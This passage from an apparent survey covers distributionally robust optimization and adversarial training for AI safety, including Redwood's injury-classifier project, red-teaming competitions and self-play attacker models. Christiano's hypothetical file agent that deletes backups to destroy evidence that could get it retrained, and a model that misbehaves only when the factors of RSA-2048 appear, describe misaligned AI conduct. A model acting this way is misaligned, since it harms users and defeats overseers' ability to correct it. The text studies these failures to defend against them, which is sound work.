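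In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses and gradients from small batches.

Adding a third group to the file agent example shows how the weights move. Now 97% of the agent's requests are in English, 2% in Welsh and 1% in Irish. The weights start equal, and $\nu$ is 2, a deliberately large value.

| Group | Loss, round 1 | Weight after update | Loss, round 2 | Weight after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
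| English | 0.10 | 19% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Welsh | 0.60 | 52% | 0.25 | 51% |
| Irish | 0.30 | 29% | 0.35 | 34% |

In round 1 the update multiplies the three weights by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$, then rescales them to sum to 1. Welsh requests now supply 52% of the gradient, compared with 2% under ERM. Suppose the next model step cuts the Welsh loss to 0.25 and makes the other two groups slightly worse. Irish is now the worst group and gains weight in round 2, but Welsh still has the most weight because the weights depend on the sum of all past losses. If the losses stayed at these values, the Irish weight would catch up with the Welsh weight after two more rounds.

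This inertia is deliberate. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. The method's run time is within 5% of that of ordinary gradient descent.

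### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on ResNet50, an image classifier, and BERT, an early language model, both small by current standards. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to tell blond from dark hair, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. On MultiNLI, the network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in that dataset often contain words such as "never". In the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence followed from the first despite a negation.

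The table gives accuracy on test data, first on average and then for the worst group.

| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
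| Tuned for each method | Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| | CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the smallest groups, but did badly on new examples from those groups. When every training loss is close to zero, so is the worst group's, and group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO gives no benefit in this regime, which holds for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds, where it already scored 17 points higher than the other method on the worst group.

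Group DRO worked much better when the networks were kept from fitting the training data perfectly. One way to do this was to make the penalty on the squared size of the parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. ERM then fit the small groups poorly. On Waterbirds, it correctly classified only 35.7% of its worst group's *training* images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

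These comparisons overstate group DRO's advantage, because the strong penalty and early stopping lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image tasks below its level under standard training. The last three rows of the table are a fairer comparison, because the settings were tuned separately for each method. There, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points and reduced average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. This tuning needs group labels, since Sagawa and colleagues chose when to stop training based on the worst group's performance in held-out data.

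They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples, because small groups are easier to overfit. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land, and would add 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ the adjustment was too large, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

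### When the weights stop mattering

The main objection to group DRO comes from a mathematical explanation of why it needs so much regularization. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that train on a weighted average of example losses, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. These include group DRO and methods that reweight a sample within a divergence ball. The paper proves that if a model has more parameters than training examples and trains until it fits them all, the weights can have almost no effect on the final model.

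A small linear model shows how reweighting training examples can leave the final parameters unchanged. The model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples. The first has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (0, 1, 0) and target 2. A gradient step under squared loss adds some multiple of each input to the parameters, so the first example can change only the first parameter, the second example can change only the second, and the third parameter stays at zero. A run that fits both examples must therefore end at (1, 2, 0). Giving the second example nine times the weight makes the second parameter reach 2 sooner, but the run still ends at (1, 2, 0).

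The general proof works the same way. The parameters can move only within the space spanned by the training inputs, and if those inputs are linearly independent, only one point in that space fits every example. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss, whose predictions under any such reweighting approach those of ERM as the width grows. For linear classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but all the methods converge to the same maximum-margin decision boundary. With a mild penalty on the parameters, if a wide network's training error under squared loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions stay within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$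 of those of the unpenalized ERM model. To make a real difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit, as Sagawa and colleagues had found.

The theorems require a network wide enough to behave almost like a linear model, training without early stopping and, for most of the results, example weights that each settle at a positive value. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping lets reweighting beat ERM on some easy tasks. They reply that reweighting brought no significant improvement on real applications in large benchmark comparisons by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Koh and colleagues, both from 2021. Their theory also poorly fits the Waterbirds result under standard training, where both methods classified every training image correctly but differed by 17 points on the worst group. That experiment trained a ResNet50 for a finite time, whereas the theorems assume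 an idealized network trained indefinitely.

If reweighting is the wrong tool, Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss so that small groups get a larger margin.

### One well-chosen dataset

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, ask whether group DRO does more than ordinary training on a better mix of data. They prove that at any local minimum of a group DRO problem, some fixed mixture of the groups has an average loss with zero gradient. Without such a mixture, a small change to the parameters could lower every group's loss at once, including the worst, so the model could not be at a minimum.

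For convex losses, any point with zero gradient is a minimum, so ERM on the right mixture gives the same answer as group DRO. For non-convex losses, it may not. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$ and two groups, whose losses are essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. The larger loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where both equal 0.76, but the average loss has a *maximum* there. At $w = 1$, the average is 0.48, because the losses are 0.96 and 0. Training on an equal mixture would therefore move away from the solution that protects the worst-off group. Słowik and Bottou believe such cases are uncommon in very large networks, but say this needs more evidence.

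Even where a suitable mixture exists, finding it takes about as much work as solving the group DRO problem. A common guess is to give every group the same total weight. When Sagawa and colleagues tested this with tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, lower than ERM.

A second result runs in the other direction. Any local minimum of the average loss on a mixture is also a local minimum of a *calibrated* DRO problem,

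$$\min_\theta \ \max_g \ \big( L_g(\theta) - r_g \big),$$

for some choice of the constants $r_g$. These constants state how much loss the developer will accept in each group, and plain group DRO sets them all equal. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, explain the danger with a group of photographs from a bad camera. Its loss is high whatever the model does, so group DRO will give up large gains elsewhere for tiny ones there.

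They suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss the model can reach when trained on that group alone. Suppose this is 0.50 for Welsh and 0.05 for English, and the current losses are 0.55 and 0.30. Plain group DRO would prioritize Welsh, which has the higher loss, even though that loss is only 0.05 above $r_g$. The calibrated version would prioritize English because its gap is larger, at 0.25.

Their illustration with a linear classifier shows how much treating groups equally can lower overall accuracy. ERM correctly classified 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority, while DRO correctly classified 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority. If the majority made up 90% of users, switching from ERM to DRO would lower overall accuracy from 93% to 83%.

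### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now use these ideas in *post-training*, when a pretrained model learns from human preferences or from problems with checkable answers. The weights are irrelevant when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, but models in post-training often don't, because they fail on many training problems.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model finds a correct answer within eight attempts, and moves problems between groups as the model improves. In one version, the adversary varies the weight of each group, using an exponential rule like the one above. In the other, it varies how many answers the model generates per problem, keeping the average at four.

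The second version is based on a square-root rule. The overall update is least noisy when each band gets answers in proportion to $\sqrt{v_b}$, where $v_b$ measures how noisy the learning signal is in band $b$. For example, if two equally common bands have noise levels of 1 and 9 and the average is four answers, the best split is two and six, which cuts the total noise by a fifth compared with four each.

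Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct. Varying the weights raised this rate from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. Varying the number of answers gave similar gains. The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, and the headline figures of about 10% are relative. Panaganti and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. The benchmarks covered mathematics and science questions and did not measure safety.

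The adversary often put the most weight on problems the model could partly solve and less on the hardest ones, probably because of how the loss is computed. The training method, GRPO, scores each answer against the average for the same problem. If every answer is wrong, none is better than the average, so the problem contributes almost nothing to the loss. The "worst-off" group by this measure therefore leaves out problems the model always gets wrong.

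*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) lets the adversary shift the preference data (prompts with pairs of candidate responses) within a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball. It reports better worst-case performance than earlier robust methods on unseen mixtures of preferences, in tests that included HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. HH is relevant to safety, but performance under a shift in preferences does not measure the rate of harmful responses.

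Sahu and Wells also find a conflict between protection and accuracy. If a KL or chi-square radius shrinks like $1/n$, slowly enough for the ball to keep covering the true distribution, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With a radius of $1/n^2$, it takes only four times as much. But for 10,000 examples that radius is $10^{-8}$, and they acknowledge that the method then behaves essentially like ERM. They present the slower rate as a proven limit for any method that keeps coverage in their introduction, but call it a hypothesis in their discussion of radii.

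Jin and colleagues split the model's own responses into spans wherever the model had given the next token a probability below 5%, and their adversary reweights these spans. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the KL version of their method reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the same method without DRO. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 69.4%, so most of this gain made up for a weak baseline. They tested only mathematics and coding, and did not measure any safety outcome.

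### Hazard categories as groups

A developer could also define groups by hazard, such as weapons, malware and destructive file operations. If 0.1% of the training examples concern destructive file operations, group DRO can raise their weight up to a thousandfold for as long as they have the highest loss. Because it reweights whole groups rather than individual examples, it can't single out mislabelled requests. This makes it an attractive way to keep common requests from outweighing rare ones when the developer knows about the hazards and has examples of them.

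A type of violation that nobody has listed has no group of its own, so its examples are scattered among the existing groups. In the example with three languages, suppose the request that leads the agent to delete a user's backups is in English and makes up one in a million of all requests. If the adversary put its entire weight on English, that request's share would rise only to 1.03 in a million. After the two rounds in the table, with English at 15%, it would have fallen to 0.15 in a million. With a divergence ball, the adversary can raise the weight of a single example that nobody has named, provided the example is in the data. Using named groups gives up that possibility in exchange for a more plausible set of shifts. Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that group DRO tolerates imperfectly specified groups, which helps when a developer has drawn the boundary of a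 known hazard slightly wrong.

For groups that are missing altogether, Słowik and Bottou recommend deploying the system experimentally, looking at the examples with the lowest accuracy, and adding any vulnerable groups they reveal before training again. This is sensible for a speech recognizer that makes more errors on a particular accent, because each early failure does the user little harm. It would work badly for the file agent. Its grader might score the deletion as a success, and even if it didn't, the agent would have to destroy somebody's backups before the developers could add the group.

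## The case for searching directly for safety violations

Advocates of adversarial search want developers to find safety violations before users do. Their case depends on how many mistakes a deployment can tolerate. Ziegler and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if no single action in it is catastrophic, and good average performance is enough in such settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly argues that training AI systems through debate might suffice where a few mistakes are acceptable, because developers can keep training the system after release. Continued training comes too late if the first mistake does irreversible damage.

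A DRO guarantee does not remove this problem, even with an ideal loss. Suppose the file agent's loss is 1 when it deletes backups without confirmation and 0 otherwise, and the developers have proved that its average stays below one in 10,000 under every plausible mix of requests. At a million requests a month, the guarantee still allows nearly 100 unconfirmed deletions each month.

### High-stakes reliability

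Ziegler and colleagues define a *high-stakes reliability* setting by an average-case metric, which measures how well the model does its intended job, and a notion of catastrophic failure that the model must avoid in deployment. For the file agent, the metric might be the share of jobs it completes properly, and the catastrophe might be deleting backups without confirmation. An agent that refuses every request avoids the catastrophe but scores zero on the metric.

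Like Christiano's oracle, the judge is available during training but not for every output after release, here because people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs but not hundreds of millions. In episode 17 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Ziegler follows Christiano in dividing the alignment of advanced AI into two problems: overseeing a system when people cannot tell whether its actions are good, and avoiding catastrophes. High-stakes reliability is only about avoiding catastrophes that overseers can recognize.

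Ordinary training can miss such failures because the inputs change after release or because the failure is too improbable to have come up in training. Ziegler and colleagues' proposal for both cases is a loop:

1. A person or a program looks for inputs on which the current model commits a violation. For the file agent, this happens on copies of file systems, so nobody loses any data.
2. A judge checks each candidate, because many apparent violations turn out to be harmless.
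3. The developers add the confirmed violations to the training data, with the correct behaviour as the target, and retrain.
4. The search starts again on the new model.

The fourth step matters because a model can learn the particular examples without learning the rule. After one round, the agent might ask for confirmation before deleting backups when a user wants to "free up disk space", but still delete them without asking when a user wants to "clear out whatever I haven't opened since March". Ziegler and colleagues say that the loop gives a model an incentive to avoid catastrophes if the attacks cover enough of the space of catastrophic inputs.

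Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so two substitutes have been proposed. One is the failure rate on examples that attackers built to cause failures. The other is how hard it is to find a new failure with a given style of attack.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Taylor's analysis already implied that random testing is a poor way to carry out the first step. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that can accept at most one accident per 100 million miles from its self-driving car. The company would have to test the car for at least that many miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough.

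The experiments used two simulators. In Driving, an agent steers a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, an agent keeps a simulated human body standing and fails if the body falls. The experimenter can choose the starting condition $x$, which is the shape of the track or the initial pose, but not the chance events that follow. Each starting condition therefore has a failure probability $f_*(x)$.

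If the experimenter knew $f_*$, they could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the agent from the starting condition where $f_*$ is highest. But learning $f_*$ from the finished agent would take far too long, because the median Humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of fewer than 300,000.

Uesato and colleagues used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, already recorded in the training logs. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then used it to predict which starting conditions would lead the finished agent to fail.

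To see why this can work, consider a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product, $f_*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how difficult the starting condition is and $h$ measures how unreliable the agent is. An early agent that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. Even a large error in the estimate of $h$ for the finished agent does not affect the search, because the ranking of starting conditions depends only on $g$.

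The search draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. Predicting risk takes very little compute compared with running an episode.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
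| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for Driving and 70 minutes for Humanoid. With that included, guided search was still 27 times faster for Driving and 61 times faster for Humanoid. A company that tested the median Humanoid agent on 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent was trained on, would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no failures.

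A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. On Humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one agent it found none, and the experimenters had to go back to random testing. An agent may learn to handle the exact cases it failed on but still fail on others, which could also happen in the third step of the loop.

Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the sample has to represent every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues sample risky starting conditions more often and correct for this with the same kind of weight that Taylor used, $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the deployment distribution and $q$ the sampling distribution. They prove that the estimate is most precise when

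$$q(x) \ \propto \ p(x)\,\sqrt{f_*(x)}.$$

Suppose 1% of the file agent's requests concern storage, and it deletes backups on one in 10,000 storage requests and one in 100 million others. That is about one deletion per million requests overall. Storage requests are about 100 times rarer than others, but the square root of their deletion probability is 100 times higher, so about half the tests should concern storage. When estimating the overall rate, the developers then count each deletion on a storage request as 0.02 of a deletion and each deletion on any other request as 2. This gives the same precision as random sampling with about 25 times fewer tests.

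The table gives the number of episodes needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The guided estimates are correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as it never gives a failing start a probability of zero. But if it gives some failing starts far too low a probability, an estimate from a limited sample will often be too low.

The method's main assumption is that the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its predecessors. This is plausible for a body that loses its balance, but less obviously true of the file agent. Early versions might delete backups because they confuse two folders, whereas the finished version might delete them because they are the largest files and removing them frees the most space. A predictor trained on the earlier failures would not detect the later ones.

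Uesato and colleagues also used their estimates to choose among 50 versions of a Humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

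The researchers did not retrain the agents on the failures they found, but before the tests they had trained the Driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than usual, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. An advocate of DRO could fairly count this result in its favor, since the training shifted the distribution of tracks rather than targeting specific failures.

### A filter for injuries in stories

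Ziegler and colleagues ran the whole loop on a language task, where no simulator can determine whether an output is a failure. Their system takes three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries include illness, death, and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They chose this task because people without special training can recognize failures and small models can perform it reasonably well. Redwood Research, which ran the project, considered it analogous to the work future engineers would have to do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

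A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction generates a sentence. A much smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another, up to 100 times. A sentence that describes an injury and passes the classifier counts as a catastrophe.

Ziegler and colleagues used an extremely strict threshold, lowering it as far as they could while human raters still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The final system discarded any sentence to which the classifier assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which hardly matters in fiction because there is always another way to continue a story. The researchers attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold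 and say that other tasks may not allow one. The file agent, for example, cannot replace a job it rates as risky with a different one.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with three sentences of story and a continuation. Three rounds of attack followed. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still scored as harmless. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked plausible replacements for any word they clicked by how much each would lower the score. Human labellers checked the results of every round. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, and each time the researchers removed the same number of ordinary ones so that any improvement would come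 from the kind of data rather than the amount.

After training, new failures took about twice as long to find. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 44 minutes in the last. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. Most examples that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones, which suggests that training had removed old failures without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

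Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a fresh random sample of 100,033 snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the filtered system produced an injury in 3.0 of every 100,000 outputs before adversarial training (confidence interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 after it (0 to 5.6). They present this as evidence that the training did not harm ordinary performance, but it also does not show that the training made injuries rarer in normal use.

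In a follow-up, Redwood Research said the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. The goal had been a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and the project "fell well short of that target". One team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to build a continuation beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which the last classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

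Redwood gives several explanations. Contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. A typical one hinted only that a character had slit somebody's throat the day before. Training on such cases did not teach the classifier to recognize injuries like exploding eyes. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse a trick many times. Redwood suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the style of these attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

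The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. With a standard cut-off of 50%, it would have labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although most contained an injury. Redwood therefore does not conclude from the project that adversarial training fails. It recommends training on the worst failures, updating the model more often, and choosing tasks in which only a *competent* model can cause a catastrophe. A weak classifier can let an injury through because it has misinterpreted the story, whereas hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings takes skill. Redwood expects that a model with such skill could also learn not to use it that way.

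Searches have since become much larger. In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in a later competition. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out attacks itself.

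### Why more testing leaves failures behind

Christiano, who proposed the Redwood project, has long doubted that more searching could be enough. In his hypothetical example, it takes $2^N$ seconds to reach the $N$th failure, so a one-day search finds 16 failures and a one-year search finds 24. A thousand times as much effort adds only ten more. After release, a million users who came across failures at the same rate would find another 20 in their first year. The real curve may be less steep, but Christiano argues that the world is far more complex than any training procedure and will produce kinds of failure that the developers' search cannot.

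Christiano does not think that every failure must be eliminated. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and does badly. In a *malign* failure, it remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. If the file agent deletes backups because it misreads a request, the failure is benign. It would be malign if the agent deleted them to destroy evidence that might lead its developers to retrain it. Christiano considers malign failures both more dangerous and more likely to be preventable in the worst case.

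Some malign failures could be impossible to trigger in a test. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a large number whose two prime factors nobody has yet found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check a candidate pair by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, so ordinary red-teaming would not expose it. Somebody may publish the factors after the model is released, and an input containing them would then trigger the failure.

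Christiano's remedy is to make the adversary's task easier by letting it submit a description of an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of the input itself. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. The permitted descriptions need limits, because even a safe model would fail if the adversary could submit "an input that would make this model delete every backup". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes weighting each description by how likely it is to apply in deployment. If one request in 100,000 fits a description and the model would delete backups on a tenth of those, the description accounts for one deletion per million requests.

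The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing the model run on such an input, so it needs interpretability. Christiano hopes this can work because gradient descent improves only those parts of a model that affect its behaviour on the training data. A part that never does anything in training cannot have become competent, so a malign failure must rely on parts that are already in use. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must in some sense be checking for them all the time, and an overseer might detect this check on ordinary inputs.

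The same tools would allow a broader definition of catastrophe. The adversary could succeed whenever the model's reasoning looks as though it could lead to a catastrophe in other circumstances. The developers could then retrain the file agent if its plans treat backups as disposable, even if it has always asked for confirmation in the end. But repeated training against an interpretability tool may remove only the failures people can understand. Christiano therefore thinks developers with any doubts about their tools should treat finding such reasoning as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

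His third aid is verification, a proof that no input causes a violation. Checking every input would prove this, but it would take impossibly long. Verifiers can shorten the proof by allowing the adversary *more* than it could really do. Suppose a tiny model turns an input $x$ between 0 and 1 into two internal values, $a = x$ and $b = 1 - x$, and misbehaves if $a + b$ exceeds a limit. The sum is always 1, but if the verifier lets the adversary set $a$ and $b$ independently, each between 0 and 1, the sum can reach 2. If the limit is 3, this proves the model safe without testing any inputs. The proof fails with a limit of 1.5, even though the model is still safe, because the verifier has allowed a combination that no input can produce.

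Proofs of this kind are very hard for large models, and they need a precise statement of what the model must not do, but nobody can write a formula for "harm". Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the human overseer as the specification, or adapting a judge so that it can evaluate the verifier's artificial cases. A commenter replied that proofs usually need unlimited fast access to the specification, while consulting human judgement takes time and effort. The commenter also doubted that any of the aids would provide a strong argument that *every* serious failure had been found, though they might well eliminate some. Christiano considers all of them difficult but has not found a decisive reason they must fail.

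## The case for treating both as one game with a learned adversary

Group DRO and the attack loop of Ziegler and colleagues have the same outline. An adversary looks for what the current model does badly, the model trains on it, and the adversary adjusts. In group DRO the adversary shifts weight between groups, and in the attack loop it supplies new inputs. On the third view, both are versions of one game,

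$$\min_{\theta} \ \max_{q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[c(\theta, x)\right],$$

in which the cost $c$ can be a training loss or a harm score, and the adversary picks the distribution $q$ of the inputs. An attacker model fits this description because it writes a different prompt each time it runs, which makes it a distribution over prompts. If the view is right, each field can use the other's results. DRO has exact formulas for the adversary's best move, and red-teaming has adversaries that can write requests nobody has on file.

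*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats red-teaming as a game between an attacker and a defender. A reward model scores each reply −1 if it is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender must be safe on every prompt. If one prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the average at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so this would not be an equilibrium. The argument only works if the attacker can send any prompt and will find the worst one.

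*MAGIC* (2026) makes the order of play explicit. The attacker picks a prompt, the defender sees it and replies, and the solution requires the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. This is stricter than requiring a low average over a distribution. It also assumes the defender can choose each reply independently. DRO matters mainly because real models cannot do that, as when the second version of the file agent improved in Welsh by getting worse at everything else.

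Some evidence suggests that the adversary should learn during training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B against an attacker that rewrites requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the model gave harmful replies 8.5% of the time when the attacker had learned alongside it, and 16.6% when the attacker had stayed fixed.

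### A language model as the second player

The DRO half of this idea came from a practical complaint. Divergence balls contain many implausible reweightings, and group DRO needs group labels. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let a generative model play the adversary. If $q_\psi$ is the distribution that a language model with parameters $\psi$ assigns to the data, parametric DRO solves

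$$\min_{\theta} \ \max_{\psi:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\psi \| p) \le \kappa} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\psi}\left[\ell(\theta, x)\right],$$

where $x$ stands for an example together with its correct label, $p$ is the data distribution, and $\kappa$ limits how far the adversary may go. The uncertainty set now contains only the distributions that this language model can represent. To make Welsh requests more probable, the model can learn something general about Welsh. To make one mislabelled request more probable, it has to memorize that request.

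Michel and colleagues could not train this game directly, and changed it in three steps.

The obvious way to train the classifier is on text that the adversary generates. But if the adversary starts writing nonsense, or attaches the wrong labels, the classifier will learn from that. They therefore keep the real training examples and use the adversary only to weight them:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{q_\psi(x)}{q_{\psi_0}(x)}\, \ell(\theta, x)\right].$$

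The correct denominator would be $p(x)$, but it is unknown, so the method uses $q_{\psi_0}$, the same language model fitted to the ordinary data. If the adversary gives a review three times the probability it had under $q_{\psi_0}$, the review gets a weight of 3. The adversary starts at $\psi_0$, where every weight is 1, so the first training step is exactly ERM.

The next difficulty is the KL limit, which is hard to enforce on a large network. They replace it with a price $\tau$ on divergence, the same move as in the derivation for the KL ball. The adversary's best distribution is then close to the exponential tilt,

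$$q^*(x) \ \propto \ p(x)\, e^{\ell(\theta, x)/\tau},$$

and the adversary's task is to make $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\psi \| q^*)$ as small as possible.

That divergence is an average over text sampled from the adversary, which makes its gradients very noisy. So they reverse it and minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^* \| q_\psi)$. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\psi$, this equals

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{\ell(\theta, x)/\tau} \log q_\psi(x)\right],$$

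where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, which they estimate over the last few batches. The adversary now trains like any other language model, on the real data, except that examples the classifier gets wrong count for more. The two directions of the KL divergence have different minima when the adversary cannot match $q^*$ exactly, and Michel and colleagues call the swap "a rather crude approximation".

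They tested these changes with a linear classifier on 10,000 points from two domains, one of them 50 times rarer than the other. ERM scored 49.8% on its worse domain. Without a limit on the adversary, the original game diverged and the classifier ended at chance. With a KL limit, accuracy on the worse domain averaged 58.4% but varied widely between runs. The relaxed and reversed objective raised it to 64.3% with little variation, though average accuracy fell to 77.0%, from 84.7% under ERM.

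### Choosing a model against old adversaries

Developers usually stop training when the average error on held-out data stops falling. This rule is a poor fit for DRO, which deliberately gives up some average accuracy. Michel and colleagues instead save the adversary at each checkpoint. They keep the model whose highest weighted validation loss under any saved adversary is lowest.

They discard any adversary whose KL divergence from the data exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats. An adversary that spreads its weight evenly over a tenth of the data gives each of those examples 10 times its weight in the data, which is exactly at this limit. The rule therefore allows an adversary to weight evenly any subset that makes up at least 10% of the data, though one with uneven weights can favour some smaller subset and stay within the limit.

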